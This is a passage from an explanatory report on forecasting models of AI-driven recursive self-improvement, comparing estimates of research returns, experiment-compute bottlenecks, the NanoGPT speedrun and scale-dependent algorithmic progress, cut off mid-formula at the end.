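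Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive.

**Research taste** is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the December version, the best researchers have 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. AI taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces the human researchers it surpasses, starting with the weakest. At first these replacements barely raise the average taste. Later the whole project relies on AI taste, which keeps improving.

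This structure makes taste the most important factor late in the forecast. Once coding labour is abundant, experiment compute becomes the bottleneck and more labour adds little, but better taste multiplies the value of every experiment. In 38% of the simulations, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of the research speed-up come faster than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before.

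With Eli Lifland's median parameters, the forecast for a "superhuman coder" moved from January 2027 in the earlier model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of the five years came from a weaker effect of AI help before that point, partly because the new model includes diminishing returns. Counting experiment compute as an input added about one year, new parameter estimates added another, and slower projected growth in compute and staff added the last. The forecasters say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did, which should make readers cautious about the next version as well.

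Part of that change has since reversed. The main milestone in this model is the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. To predict when it will arrive, the modellers first extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete. The AI Futures Project explains that by the first 2026 update, Kokotajlo thought this horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years of work to one. Lifland's median date for the milestone moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

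The August update added two other ways to date the milestone, based on company revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. Kokotajlo puts the speed-up at 2x today and thinks the amount above 1x doubles every five months. He guesses that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. Growing that amount from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. The full model gives an earlier date, partly because the doubling time shortens as automation spreads. With Kokotajlo's values, its median was October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031, according to a reader who quoted the forecast in a comment for the AI Futures Project.

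All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weak evidence because he chose the parameters for all three himself. The AI Futures Project also admits that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing beliefs, although they tried not to look at the results first.

The same update accounted for a delay that most of these models leave out. In the law of motion, a discovery raises A at once, but in practice a better training method improves AI researchers only after someone has trained a new model with it. The AI Futures Model now simulates these training runs, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

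The model is still complicated, with 33 parameters in the December version. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an alternative with eight parameters. If compute and algorithms keep advancing at current rates, its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. In most simulations, efficiency rises between 1,000-fold and 10 million-fold by 2035. Counted from early 2026, that is roughly 2x to 6x a year, not much different from today's pace. Research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold, but diminishing returns offset most of the effect on efficiency.

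### Adding up the feedback effects

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists examine how strongly improvements in algorithms speed up further improvements, and whether this feedback is enough for progress to accelerate without growth in staff or chips. They do not forecast a date.

Their unit of measurement is the elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency affects later progress in two ways. Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder, with an elasticity of 1−β. Efficiency also makes models more capable, and more capable models do more research. To get the strength of this second path, multiply the elasticities of its two steps. Then add the two paths together. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates on its own. When β is above 0, this is the same as requiring that

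r × (extra research effort from better models) × (better models from extra efficiency) > 1

The economists estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They use the 2024 language-model study's estimate that efficiency grows 3x a year. Research staff and experiment compute have also grown by about 3x a year, so r is 1. The proper calculation would weight each input by its share of spending, but those shares are unknown, and no company publishes what it spends on running AI for its own research. OpenAI did report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

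They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across AI models, 2.7 times as much training compute goes with a score about 6.5 points higher, and they assume that an equal gain in efficiency has the same effect. Progress would then keep accelerating on its own if each additional point raised research effort by more than about 15%.

The economists estimate the current strength of the feedback from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported a 4x productivity gain from AI, and the economists assume there was no gain at the start of that range. A 4x gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which puts the feedback at roughly 0.56 of the strength it would need. The economists think 4x is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point is increasing.

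Feedback below the threshold can still speed up efficiency growth a great deal. If it stayed at 0.56, efficiency would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as growth in other inputs alone could sustain.

The conclusion also depends heavily on r. If algorithmic progress is 10x a year, Ho's best guess, rather than 3x, and inputs grow at the same rate as before, r rises to 2.1 and the feedback to about 1.2, which is above the threshold. If the productivity gain is also 2x instead of 4x, the feedback falls to about 0.6. In a research note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship.

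The paper is more useful for showing where a single number for efficiency misleads. Suppose half of a training run's compute goes to a step that AI can improve and half to a step that it can't. Even if AI cuts the first step's compute to zero, the run still needs half as much compute as before, so efficiency only doubles. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall. The economists call this a growth spurt, which a model with one A and a constant β can't produce.

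### Which parameters matter most

| Model | What drives research effort | Main values | Result | What moves the result most | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Human spending, AI labour, experiment compute | r = 1.25; 10³⁶ FLOP for all cognitive tasks | All cognitive tasks by 2043; takeoff of about 3 years | Training requirement | Training requirement, size of the gap, growth of investment |
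| *GATE* | Investment that responds to returns, AI labour | Training requirement based on the brain | Human-level AI in 2034 | Probably the training requirement, as in Davidson's model | The comparison with the brain |
| AI Futures Model | Research taste, coding labour, experiment compute | Exponents of 0.5 on coding labour and 0.65 on compute; best researchers about 4x the median in taste | Automated Coder in October 2027 (Kokotajlo, from coding speed-up) | Before that milestone, the coding trend; after it, how fast AI taste improves | Taste, the milestone's threshold, the ceiling from compute |
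| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Researchers, experiment compute, AI labour | r = 1; 6.5 index points per 2.7x of efficiency | Feedback at about 0.56 of the strength needed | Research effort gained per index point | The same parameter, and the spending shares |

The AI Futures Model's forecasts depend as much on the shape of the coding trend as on its speed. In the December version, assuming that the time horizon grows at a steady exponential rate instead of an increasing one moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. After that milestone, the forecasts depend most on how quickly AI's research taste improves, and there is little evidence about this. Lifland estimated it from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. In August he raised his estimate slightly because of a new test of research taste, while Kokotajlo's was already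 higher and didn't change. The assumption that taste rises by a constant factor for each step up the human range rests partly on a survey with twelve responses.

The measured parameters are mostly growth rates for staff, chips and past efficiency. Both Davidson and Cunningham's group calculated r by dividing past growth in efficiency by past growth in inputs, so uncertainty about whether the recent rate of efficiency growth is 3x or 10x a year carries over into their forecasts of future rates. Their values of r, 1.25 and 1, are close partly by luck, because Davidson divided slow progress by slow growth in spending, while Cunningham's group divided fast progress by fast growth in inputs.

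Companies could replace some of the guesses with measurements. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and measuring how much progress each makes. That would be expensive, and a cheaper substitute would be to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

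## Will progress slow as good ideas become harder to find?

In the law of motion that most models use, a β above zero means that ideas get harder to find, so progress keeps its pace only if research effort keeps growing. Diminishing returns will therefore slow AI progress only if β is substantial and companies stop expanding their research as fast as they have. Most published estimates are of β or the ratio r = λ/β, but the growth of research effort matters at least as much.

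### What happened in other fields

The standard evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers consistently over decades, the paper divides research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity fell in almost every field. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

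The table uses the paper's *Online Appendix* (2019), which repeats the analysis using GDP per person instead of wages, with broadly similar results. The last column is 1/β, which equals r if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery.

| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | 4.4% | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Chip density (Moore's law), 1971–2014 | 5.6% | 0.2 | about 5 |
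| Semiconductor industry productivity, 1975–2011 | 4.4% | 0.3 | about 3 |
| US agriculture, 1970–2007 | 2.4% | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 (two measures) | 5.0% and 8.7% | 3.7 and 6.3 | 0.3 and 0.2 |

The yearly fall in research productivity is a poor guide to β. Research productivity fell slightly faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet β is 13 times higher for the economy. This is because chips improved much faster, so the fall was spread over many more doublings. Each doubling of chip density raised the number of researchers needed for the next doubling by about 15%. When the whole economy's productivity doubles, it takes about six times as much research effort to keep it growing at the same rate.

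Moore's law is a weak argument for a slowdown, although people often cite it. Ideas did get harder to find, but chip makers hired enough researchers to sustain the exponential trend for four decades. Corn yields are a better argument, because even a large increase in research produced little extra growth.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". Chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were in the early 1970s, so it's unsurprising that the next doubling, which adds another 32 million times the original density, takes more people than the first did. The objection is fair as a point about language, but it doesn't help someone forecasting algorithmic progress. The recent trend is a constant multiple each year, so the forecaster needs to know what each further multiple will require.

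### Returns to research in software

Efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate when r is below 1, provided research effort grows fast enough. If effort triples every year, for example, an r of 0.83 still gives efficiency growth of 2.5x a year. The value of 1 becomes a threshold only if AI systems do all the research, because gains in efficiency then also enlarge the research workforce.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed ways of estimating r in 2024 and applied them to several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how much playing strength each change adds, and the researchers converted that into the extra computing time that would have added the same strength. They measured effort by counting the tests developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards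 a Singularity?* reports an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15.

They had far less data for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, with only one average growth rate for efficiency in each field. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field. They started with a broad range of possible values for r and updated it using that one growth rate. The median was above 1 in all four fields, but none of the results was statistically significant. They put more weight on Stockfish than on these results.

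Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) later applied the same approach to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the study's central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models had the highest estimate and were the only field whose 90% interval lay entirely above 1.

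| Field | Measure of effort | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy (Bloom and colleagues) | Research spending | 0.32 | – |
| Stockfish (Epoch AI) | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.5–1.1 (95%) |
| Computer vision and reinforcement learning (Ho and Whitfill) | Papers | 1.2 or above | 0.7–2.1 and 0.4–2.7 (90%) |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | Papers | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 (90%) |
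| OpenAI, 2022–2025 (from Ho and Whitfill's inputs) | Staff and compute | about 0.96 | – |
| Leading AI companies (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*) | Staff and compute | 1 | – |

All the software estimates are well above the figure for the whole economy, so research on algorithms seems to run into diminishing returns more slowly than research in general. But the estimates don't show whether r is above or below 1.

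The separate exponents are less reliable than their ratio. Averaged over Ho and Whitfill's three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. A λ of 1.40 would mean that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio is still about right. If λ is 0.5 and the ratio holds, β is 0.36, and progress would slow much more gradually after a hiring freeze than it would with a β of 1.01.

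### How the measure of effort changes r

If a count misses the same share of researchers every year, even half of them, it still gives the right growth rate, and r depends only on growth rates. The estimate of r is biased when the number of researchers left out grows faster or slower than the number counted.

For example, language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and came largely from work on computer vision. Counting only language papers would leave out the people who developed these connections, but adding every computer vision paper would include a lot of research unrelated to language. Chan and colleagues note that the resulting error could go in either direction.

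Paper counts also leave out the compute that researchers use for experiments, so Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure based on OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7x a year and staff grew about 2.3x. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it made up roughly that share of OpenAI's research spending. Combined effort grew about 3.2x a year, while efficiency grew about 3x, which gives an r of 0.96.

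That is half the value from counting papers. Most of the gap probably comes from how effort is measured, since both calculations start from average growth in the efficiency of language models. The company figures are also biased, because they leave out universities, whose ideas OpenAI uses and whose staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the growth of effort and raise r. If the effort behind OpenAI's progress grew only 2x a year, r would be about 1.6. But ideas developed with a university's computing budget may be less useful at the largest scales, in which case leaving them out biases the estimate less.

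Efficiency growth is just as uncertain, and Ho's later guess of 10x a year would also roughly double this r. Some of the gains attributed to research effort in these estimates may have come from rising compute, in which case r is overestimated.

Estimates of r are also of limited use for predicting a slowdown, because they come from past growth rates. If forecasters assume that effort will keep growing as before, they get the past rate of progress back. The estimates add information only when forecasters expect the growth of effort to change.

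### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time, gives a closer view of whether ideas are getting harder to find. The model is allowed about 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. Every contestant uses eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same collection of web text, and every model has to reach the same score at predicting text it hasn't seen. Contestants can change nearly everything else, including the model's architecture, the training method and the code that runs on the chips.

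The contest began in May 2024 with a training time of about 45 minutes. By April 2026, 82 records had brought it below 2 minutes, which METR counts as a 33-fold speed-up.

Most of the speed-up came early. The first 18 records or so, up to January 2025, made training about 14 times faster. Over the next fifteen months, contestants made it another 2.3 times faster. The cost of human labor for each 1% improvement rose from about $200 in the early period to about $2,500 in the later one.

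The two periods involved different kinds of work, so this is weaker evidence of ideas running out than it appears. The early contestants mostly imported or adapted techniques that other people had already published, while the later improvements were mostly original. METR estimates that an original change takes about eight times as much effort per 1% improvement as a copied one.

Within the later period, each 1% gain took about 16 hours of labour, whether the record stood at three minutes or one and a half. Training became twice as fast over that range, so a β of 1 would have doubled the labour needed for a 1% gain. Because the labour stayed roughly constant, the data imply a β near zero. METR finds this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

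The 16-hour figure is rough. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants, who hold 25 of the 82 records, and asked how long six of those records had taken. The six averaged 24 hours, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR then had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's total for the six known records was 37% too low, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.62. For individual records, the model's estimates matched the contestants' figures only weakly.

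The data are too noisy to rule out a moderate rise in difficulty. Both contestants said that fewer ideas remained, but that their own tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate. One of them estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and conversation, which METR's estimate of 1,650 hours for all 82 records excludes. AI also produced or helped with some of the later records, which would hold down the human hours even if the problems were getting harder.

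The contest shows that researchers can keep finding small gains for a long time. No change in the later period was worth more than 8%, and the average size of a gain stayed steady. The contestants did not think they were short of chips. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records.

### Where the speedrun's gains came from

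Contestants can speed up training by using fewer operations or by making better use of the chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used AI models to estimate the number of operations behind each record. Savings that did not reduce the number of operations contributed only about 1.1x over the whole contest, so nearly all of the speed-up came from using fewer operations, which is algorithmic progress in the strict sense. One reason may be that the starting code already used the chips efficiently.

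Gundlach also had an AI model assign each record to one category. Architecture changes contributed most, ahead of changes to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The sorting is subjective because many records combined several changes.

The contest's 33-fold gain in two years overstates the pace of research, since the starting point resembled GPT-2, a model from 2019. Spread over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, the reduction in operations averages about 1.6x a year. Better data and better use of it may add another factor of ten, which would bring the rate to about 2.2x a year. Gundlach is much less certain of the data figure, because OpenAI published few details of how it trained GPT-2.

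The later, mostly original records sped up training by roughly 2x a year. That is somewhat above the seven-year average of 1.6x, so there is no sign in the contest that progress has fallen below its long-run rate.

It is less clear how far the speedrun's results apply to the largest models. The contest holds the data fixed, leaves out post-training and rewards tricks that work only at one model size. Its founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the innovations probably won't scale. But one innovation from the contest, an optimiser called Muon, is now widely used elsewhere. The speedrun is good evidence that a well-studied training recipe can keep improving with about the same effort per gain, but weaker evidence about how much effort the next improvement to a leading model will take.

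### If research effort stops growing

Suppose β is 1, near the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, and efficiency is growing 3x a year. If research effort then stays constant, the same effort adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year. Tadepalli gives the general formula, which in this case reduces to

A(t) / A(0) = 1 + g × t

where g is the starting growth rate, ln 3, or about 1.1. Efficiency reaches 2.1 times its starting level after one year, 4.3 times after three and 6.5 times after five. The growth rate is 1.1 divided by the level reached so far. After one year it is 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, equivalent to 1.7x a year. After three years it is down to 1.3x.

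Effort might instead keep growing at half its former rate. On a log scale, half of 3x annual growth is √3, or about 1.7x a year. Efficiency growth would eventually slow to the same rate. The table also sets λ to 1, so 3x annual growth in effort sustains 3x annual growth in efficiency.

| Research effort | Yearly pace after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Total gain in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
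| Keeps growing 3x a year | 3x | 3x | 3x | 243x |
| Grows 1.7x a year | 2.2x | 1.8x | 1.8x | 30x |
| Stops growing | 1.7x | 1.3x | 1.2x | 6.5x |

Progress slows less if β is lower. If β is 0.36, the value that goes with a more plausible λ, constant effort would still produce progress of about 1.7x a year after three years, and a total gain of 21x after five. If the speedrun's near-zero β applied everywhere, progress would hardly slow at all.

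So far, research effort has grown very fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew 2x to 3x a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3x a year. The staff figures include people who do no research, and no company has published its total research spending over time.

Research staff can't keep growing 2.5x a year for long. At that rate, a company with 3,000 researchers would have nearly 300,000 after five years. Long before then, it would be recruiting people with much less talent or experience, or competing for the same few experts at ever higher pay. This limit on hiring is a better reason to expect a slowdown than any estimate of β, unless AI systems take over enough of the work to make up for the missing recruits.

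A hiring freeze would slow progress less than the table's last row suggests, because research effort includes compute as well as staff. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, compute accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in effort. If staff numbers stopped growing but compute kept growing at its old pace, efficiency would grow about 2.3x a year in the long run by the same calculation, down from 3x.

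## Can algorithmic progress continue if compute stops growing?

The calculation that gives efficiency growth of 2.3x a year under a hiring freeze also implies that a compute freeze would slow progress more. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 2.3x a year while its compute stayed constant, efficiency would grow only about 1.3x a year in the long run. Compute growth could plausibly stop, or at least slow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points to limits on power and capital, and to local opposition, which ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

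The 1.3x figure assumes that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and that extra researchers can always make up for some of the missing compute. Both assumptions may be wrong. Some innovations save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so their benefit stops growing when the runs do. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas, so a company with a fixed stock of chips may gain little from hiring more people.

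### Innovations that pay off at scale

Earlier work implied that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed well-known innovations from a small model for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), they found that these innovations accounted for less than 10x. They estimated that other published innovations added less than another 10x.

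To explain the rest, they trained two kinds of network at a range of sizes. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language before 2017, reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, which underlies nearly all of today's language models, can compare each word directly with the words before it. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to predict text equally well. At about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 29 times less. (The paper's first version gave 6.3x and 26x.)

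For each design, the team fitted a curve of the form

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

where L is the prediction error, 1.9 is the part of the error that no model can remove, and C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's efficiency gain therefore grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute makes the gain about 2.4 times larger.

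By contrast, the benefit of later refinements to the Transformer barely changed with scale, because a version without four of them had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's. The benefit was also small. Multiplying the compute savings measured for each of the four separately gives 3.6x, but together they saved only 1.3x.

The other large scale-dependent innovation was a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that model size and data should grow at the same rate. The two approaches perform about equally well near 10²⁰ FLOP, but at the largest scales of 2025 the Chinchilla approach needs nearly 10x less compute for the same performance.

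On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues calculate. The earlier *Algorithmic progress in language models* credited the Transformer with a 7.2x gain, about a fifth of all progress, because it used a single average for every scale.

### How compute growth can look like algorithmic progress

Suppose a developer adopts the Transformer, never finds another algorithm, and trains larger models every year. The developer's efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, according to Gundlach and colleagues, but not at all when measured against the previous year's Transformer. The models improve by the same amount in both cases, and the choice of baseline only changes how much of that improvement is attributed to algorithms rather than compute.

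*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version:

ability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is larger than T, ability is T², and better algorithms add nothing until T exceeds A. A researcher who measures algorithmic efficiency by dividing ability by compute gets T. Growth in this measure looks like rapid algorithmic progress, but it comes entirely from larger training runs and ends as soon as they stop growing.

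Nobody thinks the real relationship is this extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues consider it proven that past algorithmic progress favoured large models. They cite pre-training progress of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the team extrapolated the curves by about five orders of magnitude, to 10²² FLOP. Their central estimate of the total gain by 2023 is 3,360x. Varying the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction, while keeping the curves matched to the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across that range.

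The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Among the earlier comparisons the paper cites, Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers also scaled better than LSTMs on speech, while Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between Transformers and LSTM hybrids. None of the paper's experiments tested better training data, which Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI suggests could explain most of the progress.

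### Progress on a fixed amount of compute

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) applies these results to a world where compute stops growing. In the first version of the Gundlach paper, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew. If every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same innovations would have raised it only 155-fold. The yearly gain would have fallen from about 3.5x to 1.9x, and the doubling time would have risen from 7 months to 13.

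Even 1.9x probably overstates how much algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing, because almost all of the 155x gain came from the one-time switch to Transformers.

Progress may also have depended more on scale than the paper found. It assigns a constant 2x gain to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Forethought cites two studies, one that put the gain at 7x with 10²² FLOP and another that put it at 20x with 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute. Reinforcement learning probably needs a minimum scale too, because training can't reward a model that never succeeds at a task. But one study found that filtering low-quality text out of the training data helps less as compute grows, and may eventually do harm.

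Forethought argues that forecasts for a fixed-compute world could go up as well as down. Each increase in compute makes new methods worthwhile, and researchers have had little time to explore the methods that only work at today's scale. If compute stopped growing at 10³² FLOP, they might find many useful algorithms that would have been worthless at 10²⁷. There is no evidence yet of how many such methods remain undiscovered, whereas some measurements support the slower past rate at fixed compute. The lower forecast is therefore the better default, but with more uncertainty on the upside than the historical record alone would suggest.

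A cap on the size of training runs would limit AI development for longer if algorithms improve slowly below the cap. Trying to slow research while letting compute grow would work less well, because larger runs make good ideas easier to spot. Forethought gives the example of a world that had never discovered the Transformer. At today's scale, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by 100x, so somebody would soon notice the improvement.

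### Experiments as a bottleneck

Even an innovation that works equally well at every scale has to be found, and finding it usually takes experiments. Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour and F is research effort. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is below zero, adding labour while compute stays fixed can raise F only up to a limit.

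Tom Davidson works through a case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), taking F as the pace of algorithmic progress. He gives compute and labour equal weights and sets ρ to −0.2. With compute fixed at 1, the pace is

F = (0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2))^(−5)

Ten times as much labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast, a thousand times as much makes it 10 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it 24 times as fast. As L grows without limit, the second term shrinks to zero, which leaves 0.5^(−5), or 32. Progress can therefore never be more than 32 times as fast as at the start, however many researchers the company adds.

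The ceiling is α^(1/ρ), so it depends on compute's weight, α, as well as on ρ. The last column below uses a weight of two-thirds, roughly compute's share of OpenAI's research spending.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling with equal weights | Ceiling if compute has two-thirds of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2x | 1.5x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6x | 3x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32x | 8x |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 100x | 15x |
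| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,000x | 58x |
| 0 | 1 | None | None |

Estimates of ρ from other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI researchers have cited an estimate of about −0.4 for American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of 6x with equal weights. If AI research resembles manufacturing, even unlimited labour could do little to offset a freeze on compute.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks compute limits AI research less than these figures suggest, partly because he considers the estimates a poor guide. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and he considers it very bold to extrapolate from there to a thousandfold or millionfold increase in labour. They also tend to measure short-run effects. Over longer periods, companies adapt how they work to the inputs they have, and ρ seems to be closer to zero.

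The industrial estimates also reflect the number of workers but not differences in their skill. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6x. Better researchers choose better experiments and stop failing ones sooner, so they get more out of the same chips.

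Another reply is that research depends on the number of experiments, which isn't fixed even if compute is. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller ones. He adds that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

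The work on scale-dependent innovations weakens this last point. If much of the decade's measured progress came from applying a few old ideas in ever larger training runs, a steady trend doesn't show that researchers kept finding new ideas at the same pace while running fewer large experiments.

Davidson also finds low ceilings implausible in themselves. He can't believe that an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up progress by less than 10x, and he doubts that the limit is below 30x. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. His view is an intuition, informed by conversations with AI researchers, about a situation far outside anyone's experience. The range also depends on the equal weights, since with two-thirds of the weight on compute, a ceiling of 30x would require a ρ of about −0.12.

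Davidson gives roughly the most weight to the argument that AI can improve by several routes, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck for progress to continue. He suggests that researchers might design much better experiments, extrapolate from small ones, or build better software around existing models, but gives no evidence of how far any of these could go.

### Two opposite measurements

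Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the figures from other industries with an estimate for AI companies. They reasoned that a company trying to keep costs down will use more compute per researcher as compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and that the size of this response reveals the elasticity:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, and a company responds by using four times as much compute per researcher, σ is 2.

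The first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, was 2.58, based on 27 yearly observations of four companies. A value that high would mean that labour can easily replace compute. The estimate fell to −0.10 when compute was replaced with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. This number is the company's research compute divided by the compute in its largest training runs. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

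The results are opposite because the two prices moved in opposite directions. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if it could replace labour. But training runs grew so fast that a frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. That companies spent a larger share on compute even as experiments became more expensive suggests that they couldn't easily use labour instead.

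Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. In the version with near-frontier experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of experiments never changed. The ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. According to a later estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs and 90% went to experiments. The first result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold.

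The study is still useful because it shows that the disagreement is about whether researchers can rely on small experiments or must test ideas near frontier scale. Labour can get a lot of progress out of a fixed stock of chips only if small experiments are good enough.

Small experiments can reveal that a method will improve with scale, as long as the trend continues, but they can also mislead. Kaplan's mistaken recommendation to favour larger models came partly from extrapolating small experiments, and developers followed it for about two years. Gundlach and colleagues, however, used tiny models to detect that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, in three days on eight older chips. They succeeded because they measured the trend across several model sizes. A test at one size would have shown a gain of only about 8x.

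Compute may not be the main constraint on today's AI agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had an agent repeat eight research projects on faster chips, with three attempts at each. The resulting papers' average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, which the paper attributes to poor experiment design. However, the projects were small, and results from an agent that designs experiments badly don't show how much compute a good researcher would need.

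### What a compute slowdown would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast what happens if compute is the bottleneck. They use the same law of motion as most takeoff models, but with experiment compute as the only research input. In the long run, efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. Training compute and efficiency both contribute to METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, so

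growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

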